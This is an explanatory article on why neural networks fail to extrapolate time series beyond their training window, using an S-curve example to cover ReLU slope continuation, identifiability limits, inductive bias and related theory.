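# Why neural networks fail to predict beyond their training window

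## What it means to predict beyond the training window

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs are close to those in a set of known examples. Forecasters use networks to predict time series such as electricity consumption, exchange rates or weekly cases of influenza. Their examples come from a limited period, the training window, and they want to predict values after it. Predicting outside the training window is called extrapolation. Neural networks tend to extrapolate badly, even when they reproduce the training data almost perfectly, and they fail in a few recognisable ways.

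Most of machine learning concerns generalisation in the usual statistical sense, which means low error on new examples from the same region as the training examples. Extrapolation is a harder task, and Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) separate the two in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* Sarle, who maintained a FAQ on neural networks, distinguished extrapolation from interpolation informally: interpolation applies to cases that nearby training cases more or less surround, and extrapolation is everything else. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a measurable definition in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. The extrapolation error is the average loss between the trained network's output f(x) and the true function's value g(x), when x comes from a distribution P over inputs outside the training region. A low error on held-out points inside the window does not limit this error, because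 the two averages are taken over different inputs.

### A series with three phases

One series will serve as the example throughout, the S-curve

y(t) = 100/(1 + e^(−t)).

Curves like this occur when growth has an upper limit, as when a new product spreads through a market of fixed size. Early on, e^(−t) is so large that the 1 added to it hardly matters, so y(t) is close to 100e^t and grows almost exponentially, with values of 0.7 at t = −5, 1.8 at t = −4 and 4.7 at t = −3. Around t = 0 the curve is nearly a straight line, passing through 26.9, 50 and 73.1 at t = −1, 0 and 1. It then flattens, reaching 88.1 at t = 2 and 98.2 at t = 4, and approaches 100 without reaching it.

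The slope of the curve is y(1 − y/100). While y is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so the slope is roughly proportional to y. As y nears 100, that factor approaches 0, and so does the slope. The slope reaches its maximum of 25 at t = 0.

### How a network turns a time into a value

The simplest useful network takes a single number t and returns

f(t) = c + Σ a_i σ(w_i t + b_i).

Each term of the sum is one unit. The unit multiplies the input by a weight w_i, adds a constant b_i, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a weight a_i, sums the results and adds c. The units together form a hidden layer, so called because it sits between the input and the output.

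The two relevant families of activation function are ReLU and saturating activations. ReLU is max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and a straight line for positive x, so each ReLU unit adds one kink to the curve, at t = −b_i/w_i. Saturating activations approach a constant on both sides. Sarle gives two common examples, the hyperbolic tangent tanh and the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A sigmoid unit adds a soft step of height a_i, centred at t = −b_i/w_i, with a steepness that depends on w_i. With enough kinks or steps in the right places, a network can trace almost any curve.

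In a deeper network, each further layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies σ again, and the last layer's outputs go into a final weighted sum. Such a network is called feedforward because information moves only from input to output. The older term is multilayer perceptron.

Training usually means gradient descent on squared error. Given observations y_1, …, y_n at times t_1, …, t_n, the loss is

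L = (1/n) Σ (f(t_j) − y_j)².

The procedure starts from random weights. At each of thousands of steps, it computes how L would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. For an output weight a_i, the derivative is (2/n) Σ (f(t_j) − y_j) σ(w_i t_j + b_i), which is twice the average of the errors at the training times, each multiplied by the unit's activation at that time.

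Every term in the loss L refers to a time inside the training window. But the weights define f for all t, so each step that improves the fit inside the window also changes f outside it, and training doesn't check whether those changes improve the forecast.

### Two ways to set up a forecast

The formula above is an example of time-index regression, in which the network receives the time and returns the value. In lagged-window forecasting, the network instead receives the last few values of the series and predicts the next one or more. *Learning Deep Time-index Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes the two as ŷ(t+1) = f(t+1) and ŷ(t+1) = f(y(t), y(t−1), …), and notes that the lagged form is far more common.

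When a network's input is time, every forecast is an extrapolation, because future times lie outside the training window. Rescaling time so that the window runs from 0 to 1 does not help, since the future then begins just above 1. Woo and colleagues give an example of a network that fits the historical data closely but produces no meaningful forecast. Their average results show a less severe failure. They trained a network of this kind from scratch on each stretch of recent data from an electricity transformer, using measurements such as load and oil temperature taken every 15 minutes. Its mean squared error over the next day was 0.251, about 50% higher than the 0.166 for a version trained specifically to extrapolate. Over seven and a half days, the errors were 0.443 and 0.383.

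Lagged inputs behave differently because they leave the training range only if the series does. If the series is a clean sine wave and the training window covers a few full cycles, every later run of values repeats one from the training data, so the network can go on interpolating indefinitely.

The S-curve does. Sample it once per time unit and let the network see a single past value. The rule it has to learn is exact and never changes:

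y(t+1) = 100·e·y(t) / (100 + (e − 1)·y(t)).

If the training window ends at t = 0, the training pairs have inputs up to y(−1), which is 26.9, but the first forecast needs the rule at y(0), which is 50. A lagged network following a rising series is therefore extrapolating too, in the value of the series instead of in time. To forecast several steps ahead, some networks return the whole horizon at once, while others produce a recursive forecast, in which each prediction, with any error it contains, becomes an input for the next.

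### Three typical failures

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3 and tested them between −6 and 6. All the networks fitted the training range almost exactly. Beyond it, a ReLU network continues in a straight line at its last slope. The parabola's slope near x = 3 is about 6, so the prediction follows roughly 6x − 9 and gives about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off instead, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These levels had little to do with the last training value, which was 9 at both ends.

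In the remaining type of failure, some networks given inputs far from the training data drift towards the constant that would have minimised training loss if they had ignored the input. Under squared error, that constant is the mean of the training targets. Rocha and colleagues consider this failure more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible, middling prediction than an extreme one.

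The table uses simple arithmetic to show what each type of extrapolation would predict for the S-curve. The training window starts at t = −6, and the idealised forecasts are for four time units after it ends. The plateau forecast stays at the last observed value, which is a more favourable assumption than the sigmoid network's results on the parabola would support.

| Window ends at | True value four units later | Last slope continued | Plateau at last value | Training mean |
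|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 88.1 | 53.9 | 11.9 | 3.1 |
| t = 0 | 98.2 | 150.0 | 50.0 | 11.5 |
| t = 4 | 100.0 | 105.3 | 98.2 | 40.2 |

When a series follows an S-shaped curve, continuing the slope from the end of the window gives forecasts that are far too low if the window ends in the exponential phase and far too high if it ends in the middle. Holding the last value fails badly in both cases but is nearly perfect once the series has flattened, even though the rule is the same. A single good forecast beyond the window is therefore weak evidence that a network has captured the process. Whether a network continues a slope or levels off depends largely on its activation function, while drift to an average depends more on normalisation inside the network and on the loss.

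### Why universal approximation does not help

The failure of neural networks to predict beyond their training window may seem to contradict a famous result. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved that a network with one hidden layer of saturating units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given enough units. ReLU networks have the same property.

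The theorem guarantees the approximation only on a compact set, which for a time axis means something like an interval with two endpoints. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes this condition in its definition of convergence, which requires the largest error to shrink to zero on every compact set. For a training window from −6 to 0, some network stays within 0.01 of the S-curve throughout the window, but the theorem does not limit that network's output at t = 4.

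If we choose an interval that includes the future, such as −6 to 20, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it gives no way to find them from data that stop at 0. For example, a single sigmoid unit with a = 100, w = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 matches the S-curve exactly at all times. Many other settings of a larger network fit the early data just as well, and nothing in gradient descent favors the exact solution.

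Hornik and colleagues also proved a version that does not require a bounded region. In this version, two functions count as close if they differ noticeably only on inputs whose total probability is small. When the probabilities describe where the training inputs come from, the times after the window have a total probability of zero, so an error of any size there does not change the distance between the functions.

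More units and more data improve the fit inside the window. When Rocha and colleagues fitted the parabola with twelve ReLU units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network placed its kinks better. Extra layers can add kinks to fit the data, but there are no data to fit past the last observation.

A stronger theorem could cover the whole time axis only for some functions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), approximation over an unbounded space is usually impossible without conditions on how the function grows or decays. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) shows that networks with the usual activations can approximate any continuous function that fades to zero in every direction, with one error bound for all inputs. They cannot do this for sin x or e^x. In one dimension,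 a network of saturating units approaches a constant far from the origin, while the sine keeps swinging between −1 and 1, so the error returns to at least 1 in every cycle. A ReLU network becomes a straight line far from the origin, which cannot follow the sine either, and the exponential outgrows every straight line.

In 1989 Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure of a neural network in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Inputs from outside the training window can also cause failure.

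### Early reports

In 1990 and 1991, M. A. Kramer and J. A. Leonard reported that multilayer perceptrons behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, attributed the anomalies to a mismatch between application and technique, which they traced to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation problems. Later authors have sometimes made the paper sound more critical of neural networks than it was. Xu and colleagues cite it as an early demonstration that networks fail to extrapolate simple polynomials, but its subject was classifiers, and Barnard and Wessels were defending the perceptron. The description fits the other paper Xu and colleagues cite for this point, Haley and Soloway's "Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks" (1992).

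A Usenet participant asked whether a network trained on cos x between −π and π would return cos x elsewhere. Armstrong (1993) replied that it almost certainly would not, and that the best one could hope for was a constant close to −1, the value of the cosine at both ends of the window. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that even for the identity function, where the output should equal the input, how the experimenter encodes the input markedly affects extrapolation.

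*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same experiment as the Usenet one, but with a sine instead of a cosine and a network of five hidden layers with 256 tanh units each. Between −π and π, the network's relative error was 0.3%. From π to 3π, its curve continued smoothly and eventually levelled off, and the relative error was 155.9%. Predicting zero everywhere would have given a relative error of 100%.

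## Why the training data cannot settle what comes next

The tanh network matched a sine inside its training window but failed to follow it beyond. No training procedure, whatever the network, could have determined the continuation from the data alone. If one function fits the observations, adding any function that is zero inside the window gives another that fits equally well, and the two can differ by any amount outside it. Dakhmouche and Gorji therefore call extrapolation an ill-posed problem in general.

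### An S-curve and an exponential

Suppose a forecaster sees the S-curve only from t = −8 to t = −4, during its early growth. An obvious alternative is the exponential 100e^t. Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives 1 + e^t, so the relative gap between them is e^t, which is at most 1.8% inside the window.

| t | S-curve | Exponential | Gap relative to the S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.03% |
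| −4 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14% |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 4 | 98.2 | 5,460 | 5,460% |

Both curves are smooth, rise steadily, and have short formulas. With measurement errors of a few percent, a handful of observations would fit either one.

### How often any method can pick the right curve

More observations help, because random errors average out. Aguilar and colleagues proved a limit on how much they help. They assume n observations at random times in the training window, each equal to the true value plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The true function is one of two known candidates, and the root-mean-square difference between the candidates over the window is at most ε. A method looks at the data and picks a candidate. Whatever the method, there is at least one candidate that it identifies correctly, when that candidate is true, with probability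 at most

Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof treats each candidate's predictions at the n observation times as a point in n-dimensional space. The data are one of these two points plus noise. The best method picks the nearer point, and it errs only if the noise toward the other point exceeds half the distance S between them. Noise in any single direction has standard deviation σ, so the best method succeeds with probability Φ(S/2σ). The average of S² over random observation times is at most nε². Since Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², the average success rate is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ). The same bound applies to any method's success rate on its worse candidate, which cannot exceed its average over the two.

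With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of Φ(0.5), or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Raising the limit to 95% would take about 1,080 observations.

These numbers are close to those for the S-curve and 100e^t. If the observation times are spread evenly from −8 to −4, ε is about 0.008, and 100 observations with the same noise give a limit of 0.66. Some other exponentials, such as 95.2e^(0.992t), are even closer to the S-curve. This one differs from it by only about 0.001 over the window, which lowers the limit to 0.52 and raises the number of observations needed for 95% to roughly 100,000. Its forecast for t = 4 is about 5,030.

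Forecasters often choose between models by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, fit each model to all but one part, score it on the part left out, and repeat for every part. This guards well against overfitting, but the theorem still applies because it covers every method that chooses using only the same n observations. Holding back a random fifth of the window as a validation set has the same weakness, since both candidates predict nearly the same values at those points.

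### Knowing that the series is an S-curve

A forecaster might have good reason to expect an S-curve, for instance because the market for a product is finite, but still has to estimate the ceiling. A logistic curve, the type used here, has only three parameters (growth rate, time of steepest growth and ceiling), so three exact values are enough to determine it.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this rarely works in practice. They describe an S-curve by the equation

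y′ = k·H(y)·y,

where k is the early growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling. In the running example, k = 1 and H(y) = 1 − y/100. Early observations give a good estimate of k. But H is still close to 1 at that stage, so they contain little information about where it will reach 0. There are also S-curves whose damping starts abruptly. If H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, growth is purely exponential up to that point, and even unlimited noise-free observations would not reveal the ceiling.

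Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They sampled five noisy points before its steepest part, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the estimates look more accurate than they were, because the method allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data cover only the early and middle phases.

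A recent dispute about AI progress shows the same problem in real data. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, and these estimates appeared to grow exponentially. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to 15 leading systems released between February 2019 and November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The S-curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

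The comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons unrelated to future growth. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it directly to the task lengths, while METR fitted a line to their logarithms. The date the S-curve gives for its steepest point is also suspect. In a simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to early data tended to place the steepest point near the date of the forecast, until the actual steepest point was reached. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative and acknowledged that data alone cannot rule out either shape. A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four shapes, including one that levels off, fitted equally well but produced diverging forecasts.

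METR continued to add systems until May 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reproduces the extended plot, which still shows exponential growth. The new observations count against a slowdown starting in mid-2025 but are compatible with a later one.

### When noise is small

The limit Φ(√n·ε/2σ) approaches 1 as the noise shrinks. With σ = 0.001 instead of 0.1 in the earlier calculation, the best method would almost never pick the wrong candidate. But that method is given both candidates in advance, while gradient descent can stop at a function that resembles neither of them outside the window. Even choosing among a few ready-made models can go wrong. In a low-noise trial on a sine, Aguilar and colleagues found that cross-validation chose the right inputs in 81.3% of cases and otherwise chose polynomials that nearly matched the sine inside the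 window.

An experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows how much extrapolation depends on the choice of model. It compared a power law, x², with an exponential, 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and between those points they differ by about 7.5% of the typical size of x². At x = 10, the power law gives 100 and the exponential gives 262,144. The team drew 150 training points from [1, 2], added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and tested the fitted models on [2, 10]. The noise is low enough for the best method to tell the two functions apart almost every time.

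They fitted the models in different coordinates. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns the power law into a straight line, log y = 2 log x, while taking the logarithm of y alone does the same for the exponential. In each case, they compared ordinary linear regression with a tanh network the same size as the one in their sine experiment. The table gives each forecast's error against both functions, including the one that did not generate the data. Each figure is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the mean true value, averaged over three runs.

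| Data from | Coordinates | Model | Error on [1, 2] | Error on [2, 10] against x² | Error on [2, 10] against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | log x, log y | Regression | 1.0 | 3.2 | 99.8 |
| x² | x, log y | Regression | 3.2 | Far above 9,999 | 13.5 |
| x² | log x, log y | Network | 1.4 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| x² | x, y | Network | 1.2 | 85.1 | 100.0 |
| 4^(x−1) | x, log y | Regression | 1.1 | Far above 9,999 | 12.8 |
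| 4^(x−1) | log x, log y | Regression | 3.1 | 5.6 | 99.8 |
| 4^(x−1) | x, log y | Network | 1.5 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| 4^(x−1) | x, y | Network | 1.4 | 88.3 | 100.0 |

The coordinates affected the regression forecasts far more than the data did. When only y was log-transformed, the forecast stayed within 12.8% of the exponential if the data came from the exponential, and within 13.5% if they came from the power law. When both variables were log-transformed, it followed the power law in either case. Errors inside the window were about 1% with the right coordinates and 3% with the wrong ones, so a careful analyst could have chosen correctly here. But the network's error inside the window was not a guide to its error outside. In the original coordinates, its error on the power law was 1.2% inside the window, almost as low as the best regression's, and 85.1% outside.

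Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, but this barely helped the network. On the log scale, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs extend to 2.30. Linear regression can only continue the line, whereas a tanh network eventually levels off. The network's error was 83.3%, slightly better than the error of about 90% from always predicting 4, the last true value in the training window. Aguilar and colleagues used only tanh networks, so their experiment does not show how a network that continues in a straight line would do in the same coordinates.

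### Inductive bias

When several functions fit the data equally well, something other than the data has to select one. Machine learning researchers call whatever makes a method select one function over another its inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that a method needs this bias because deduction alone does not connect seen data to unseen data, so every inference from one to the other depends on assumptions about structure.

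A network's inductive bias comes from its activation function, its architecture, its starting weights, and the path gradient descent takes from those weights. The forecaster adds more bias by choosing the inputs and outputs. Aguilar and colleagues describe these choices as a transformation of the input, a transformation of the target, and a class of functions to connect them. When the network in their power-law experiment used the logarithms of both the input and the target, the transformations were suitable but the class of functions was not.

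Sometimes the extra information is explicit. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) assumes that noisy samples from one region cannot determine a function in another. Its method therefore requires functions already known to be close to the true one outside the sampled region, such as the output of a coarse physical simulator.

A more general proposal is to prefer the simplest function that fits. Dakhmouche and Gorji measure simplicity by the differential equation a function satisfies. For the window from −8 to −4, this rule would favour the exponential (y′ = y) over the S-curve (y′ = y(1 − y/100)). If the S-curve were the true function, the exponential would be too high by a factor of more than 50 at t = 4.

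Simplicity also depends on how the function is written. If the forecaster replaces y with log(y/(100 − y)), the S-curve becomes the straight line t, while the exponential becomes t − log(1 − e^t), which is undefined from t = 0 onwards. The S-curve is clearly simpler in these coordinates, but they include the ceiling of 100, which the forecaster could not have learned from the early data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more generally that the choice of language is part of the inductive bias, and treats a preference for simple models as a substantive assumption about which models are good.

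### The no-free-lunch objection

That learning requires inductive bias is an old result. In the 1990s, Wolpert and Schaffer proved the theorems now called the no-free-lunch theorems, which are often read as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any rule for guessing from the previous days makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight sequences are equally probable, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

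Aguilar and colleagues argue that their limit does more than repeat the no-free-lunch theorems, which need a world in which almost anything can happen. In those theorems, all methods perform equally well on average because every possible pattern counts the same, however erratic. In such a world, even interpolation is hopeless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly object that giving all patterns equal probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Once we assume that nearby inputs usually have similar outputs, some methods do better than others at filling gaps between observations.

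Assuming smoothness doesn't help to choose between the S-curve and the exponential, because both are smooth, and these two candidates are enough to produce the limit. The limit also depends on the amount of data, whereas the no-free-lunch average is the same for any sample that doesn't cover every possible case.

Extending the window also helps with only one of the two problems. In the no-free-lunch world, it would reveal nothing about the remaining times. With two known candidates, a short extension can be enough to tell them apart. At t = −2, the S-curve and 100e^t differ by 1.6, which is 16 times the noise of 0.1 used earlier, so a single observation there would distinguish them.

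The reply answers the charge of repetition, but the two results are less distinct than it suggests. Assuming that y cannot exceed 100 is fairly ordinary, and it rules out the exponential without new data. Aguilar and colleagues would count this as choosing the process in advance, using information that the window cannot provide. Their contribution is to show that assumptions strong enough for interpolation can still be too weak for extrapolation. They describe their proof technique as classical and don't claim to have discovered that learning needs an inductive bias.

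Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish between procedures that take only data and procedures that also take a model from the user. Least squares is the second kind, because it picks the member of a given family with the smallest squared error. If a forecaster supplies the family of logistic curves, least squares is a reasonable way to choose among them, but the family itself needs a separate justification. A procedure that takes only data must have an inductive bias built in. A standard network with a fixed architecture and training recipe, given only times and values, is such a procedure, so its forecast beyond the window depends on a bias that the forecaster may never have chosen deliberately.

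## Why ReLU networks continue the last slope

The formula for a time-index network built from ReLU units guarantees that its forecast eventually becomes a straight line, whatever the data look like. Training determines the line's slope and how soon after the training window it begins.

### The slope of the tail

With ReLU as the activation, the formula for one hidden layer becomes

f(t) = c + Σ a_i max(0, w_i t + b_i).

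Each unit has a kink at time t = −b_i/w_i, called its breakpoint. A unit turns on at its breakpoint if w_i is positive and turns off there if w_i is negative. While a unit is on, it adds a_i·w_i to the slope of f. No unit turns on or off between neighbouring breakpoints, so f is a straight line there.

Because the network has finitely many units, it has a last breakpoint. After that, every unit with a positive w_i stays on and all the others stay off, so the slope remains at

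s = Σ a_i w_i, summed over the units with w_i > 0.

The same sum over the units with negative w_i gives the slope before the first breakpoint. These two sums determine the slopes of the network's tails, which are its outputs far beyond either end of the training window.

Three units are enough to pass through the S-curve's values at t = −3, −2, −1 and 0:

f(t) = 4.7 + 7.2·max(0, t + 3) + 7.8·max(0, t + 2) + 8.1·max(0, t + 1).

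The slope is 7.2 after the first breakpoint, 15.0 after the second and 23.1 after the third, which is at t = −1. It stays at 23.1 from there on. At t = 4 the network returns 142.4, while the S-curve has reached 98.2. The network returns 4.7 for all t below −3 because it has no units with negative w_i.

Deeper ReLU networks also end in a straight line. Once t has passed the last breakpoint in the first layer, every output of that layer is a straight line in t. Each unit in the second layer receives a weighted sum of these lines, which is also a straight line and can cross zero at most once more. After the last of these crossings, the second layer's outputs are straight lines too, and the same is true of each later layer in turn. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved this for any fixed depth and width and any number of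 inputs. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the output of a ReLU network approaches a linear function whose coefficients depend only on the direction. Their proof uses only the activation's behaviour at very large positive and negative values, so it extends to variants such as Leaky ReLU and Swish, which approach straight lines far from zero.

The theorem doesn't specify how far the last breakpoint is from the training window. If it were a hundred time units after the window, the eventual straight line would hardly matter to a forecaster.

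### Where training puts the breakpoints

Putting a breakpoint after the training window doesn't directly reduce the loss that gradient descent minimizes. But the initial weights are random, so some breakpoints may start there, and training doesn't necessarily remove them.

A unit's breakpoint can lie after the last observation. If w_i is positive, such a unit is off at every training time. Its activation is zero at those times, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each of its weights is zero, and the weights keep their random starting values. The unit then switches on during the forecast. If w_i is negative, the unit is on at every training time and acts as a sloping line, which gradient descent can use to fit the data. It then switches off during the forecast. In both cases the slope changes by a_i·|w_i| at a time for which there are no data.

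How much breakpoints move during training depends on the relative size of the weights. The derivatives for w_i and b_i both contain the factor a_i, so a unit's breakpoint moves more easily when its output weight is large. In *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) showed that with very small gradient descent steps, a_i² − w_i² − b_i² stays constant for each unit during training. The starting weights therefore determine which of two regimes applies. When the output weights dominate, breakpoints travel and gather at the observations, and the network comes close to connecting the observations with straight lines. When the input weights dominate, breakpoints hardly move, and training mainly adjusts the output weights. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) describes the same two regimes and also finds that breakpoints cluster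 near the data points at intermediate settings.

The second regime produces smooth curves. Williams and colleagues fitted ten points from a square wave by training only the output weights. As they added units, the network approached a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces, with zero curvature at both ends. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved a more precise version for weights that start from a uniform distribution. They showed that, after a suitable straight line is subtracted from the data, the change that training makes to a network with n units differs from such a spline by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. A curve with zero curvature at its end can continue smoothly as a straight line, but their theorem covers only the range of the data, so it does not rule out changes of slope beyond that range.

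A penalty on large weights gives a firmer result. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) considers the one-layer networks that pass exactly through the observations with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Minimising that sum is equivalent to minimising the total change in slope along the curve. A breakpoint after the last observation would add to the total without improving the fit, so the best networks have none. They all follow a straight line through the last two observations and continue it indefinitely. Hanin's networks include an extra linear term, and neither that term nor the constants b_i count towards the penalty. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent with a small, fading penalty arrives at these networks.

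A line through two points is very sensitive to noise. Suppose a forecaster observes the S-curve every 0.1 time units, and each value has an error with standard deviation 0.1. The slope between the last two observations then has an error of about 1.4, which leads to an error of about 5.7 in a forecast four time units ahead. Observing twice as often would roughly double both errors, because the two points would be half as far apart. If a network fits the data less exactly, its last segment covers more observations, so the slope is less sensitive to noise.

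### How soon the line begins

The argument about a last breakpoint fails for an infinitely wide network, which can have breakpoints arbitrarily far out. Theorists often study this case because it makes training easier to analyze. If the network is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, each weight moves so little that training becomes equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. The network's similarity function is called its neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

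Xu and colleagues proved that the slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in this way, still approaches a constant as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. At distance t, the slope's deviation from that constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, so going ten times as far cuts the bound to a tenth.

Only units that have yet to switch can still change the slope, so their number determines how quickly it settles. For a single input, suppose w_i and b_i start as independent normal variables with the same spread, and training barely moves them. The fraction of breakpoints beyond a time t > 0 is then arctan(1/t)/π, which is 25% at t = 1, about 10% at t = 3 and 3% at t = 10. For large t, this fraction is close to 1/(πt), and the slope settles at the same rate.

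Unlike the theorem of Ziyin and colleagues, this result gives a rate and covers networks with no last breakpoint. It doesn't determine how the network behaves just after the training window, because the constant multiplying 1/t depends on the training data and can be large.

Xu and colleagues tested this with more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and training settings, using networks with two or four layers and widths from 64 to 512. The targets were quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions with up to eight inputs. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions and found where each one left the training region. From there they recorded the network's predictions at steps of a tenth of the training range, out to ten times the range, and fitted a straight line to them. In the main text they report that R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99,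 but in the appendix they report that this was true in more than 96% of cases.

Either version is strong evidence that the tails are nearly straight over long distances. It is weaker evidence about the first part of the forecast, because R² over such a long stretch is not very sensitive to an early bend. A path whose slope is 2 for the first tenth of the stretch and 1 for the rest has an R² of 0.997. That bend could matter more than the rest of the path to a forecaster interested in the next few time steps.

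### How far the line goes wrong

In the earlier parabola example, the gap between x² and the ReLU network's line, 6x − 9, is (x − 3)², so it grows from 9 at x = 6 to 49 at x = 10.

The network also uses straight lines inside the window, but their error there is small. Rocha and colleagues bound the error of a chord between two points on a curve at h²/8 times the largest second derivative, where h is the width of the piece. For x², whose second derivative is 2, pieces half a unit wide keep the error to about 0.06 or less. More units allow narrower pieces, which reduce the error further. Beyond the last observation, a single line continues indefinitely. If that line is a tangent and the second derivative stays constant, the error at a distance d is d²/2 times the second derivative, so doubling the forecast horizon quadruples the error.

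The S-curve's curvature changes, so the pattern is less regular. The table shows the forecast minus the true value when a network continues the exact slope at the end of the window.

| Window ends at | Slope there | 1 unit later | 2 units later | 4 units later | 10 units later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 10.5 | −4.5 | −17.1 | −34.2 | +16.9 |
| t = 0 | 25.0 | +1.9 | +11.9 | +51.8 | +200.0 |
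| t = 4 | 1.8 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 | +15.9 |

Over the first time unit, the window ending at t = 0 gives a much better forecast than the one ending at t = −2, but after four time units its forecast is by far the worst. The S-curve has no curvature at t = 0, so the tangent fits it closely for a while. A forecaster who checked the first new observation after the window would have found the network off by less than 3% and might have trusted it for much longer.

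The line extended from t = −2 is too low at first because growth is still speeding up. It crosses the curve at about t = 6.4 and stays too high after that. At t = 4 the remaining slope is only 1.8, but a forecast from there passes the ceiling of 100 about one unit later and reaches 116 at t = 14. A ReLU network can produce a level forecast only if the a_i·w_i of its active units sum to exactly zero, and small errors in fitting the last few points prevent that.

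The same drift can occur when a network is fitted to real measurements. Ziyin and colleagues fitted a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units to 25 readings of one person's body temperature, taken over ten days. All the readings lay between 35.5 and 37.5 °C, but the network predicted more than 39 °C for a time twenty days after the last reading.

### When a straight line is right

Continuing the last slope is correct if the true function is a straight line beyond the training window. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well under many training settings, but not quadratics, cosines or square roots.

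A ReLU network can extrapolate accurately even when the true function is not linear everywhere. The absolute value |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval containing 0 extrapolates it with essentially no error. They conclude that the network must be able to represent the true function exactly and that the training data must include every one of its corners. For example, a ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it would not produce the other forty-seven.

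Rocha and colleagues take such successes as evidence that the failures elsewhere come from representation, not imperfect training. But Xu and colleagues found that one network extrapolated |x| correctly while another, with different training settings, failed. Both networks could represent the function and were trained on data that included its corner, so training still made a difference.

Suppose the true function is linear and the training inputs come from a connected region that includes points in every direction from the origin, such as a cube with the origin inside it. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide one-layer ReLU network then converges to the true function everywhere as the number of observations grows. With d input variables, just 2d training points are enough if they form opposite pairs and the pairs lie at right angles to each other. The team computed the infinitely wide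 network's predictions directly for 100 such training sets, and the test errors were zero to machine precision.

With a single input there are only two directions, positive and negative. A time index that starts at 0 covers only the positive one, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply, though a forecast can still succeed. The proof deals with networks that have no constants b_i, and with one input all their breakpoints are at t = 0. Every unit that is on during the window therefore stays on afterwards, so the data determine the slope for all positive times. They don't determine the slope for negative times, but a forecaster does not need it.

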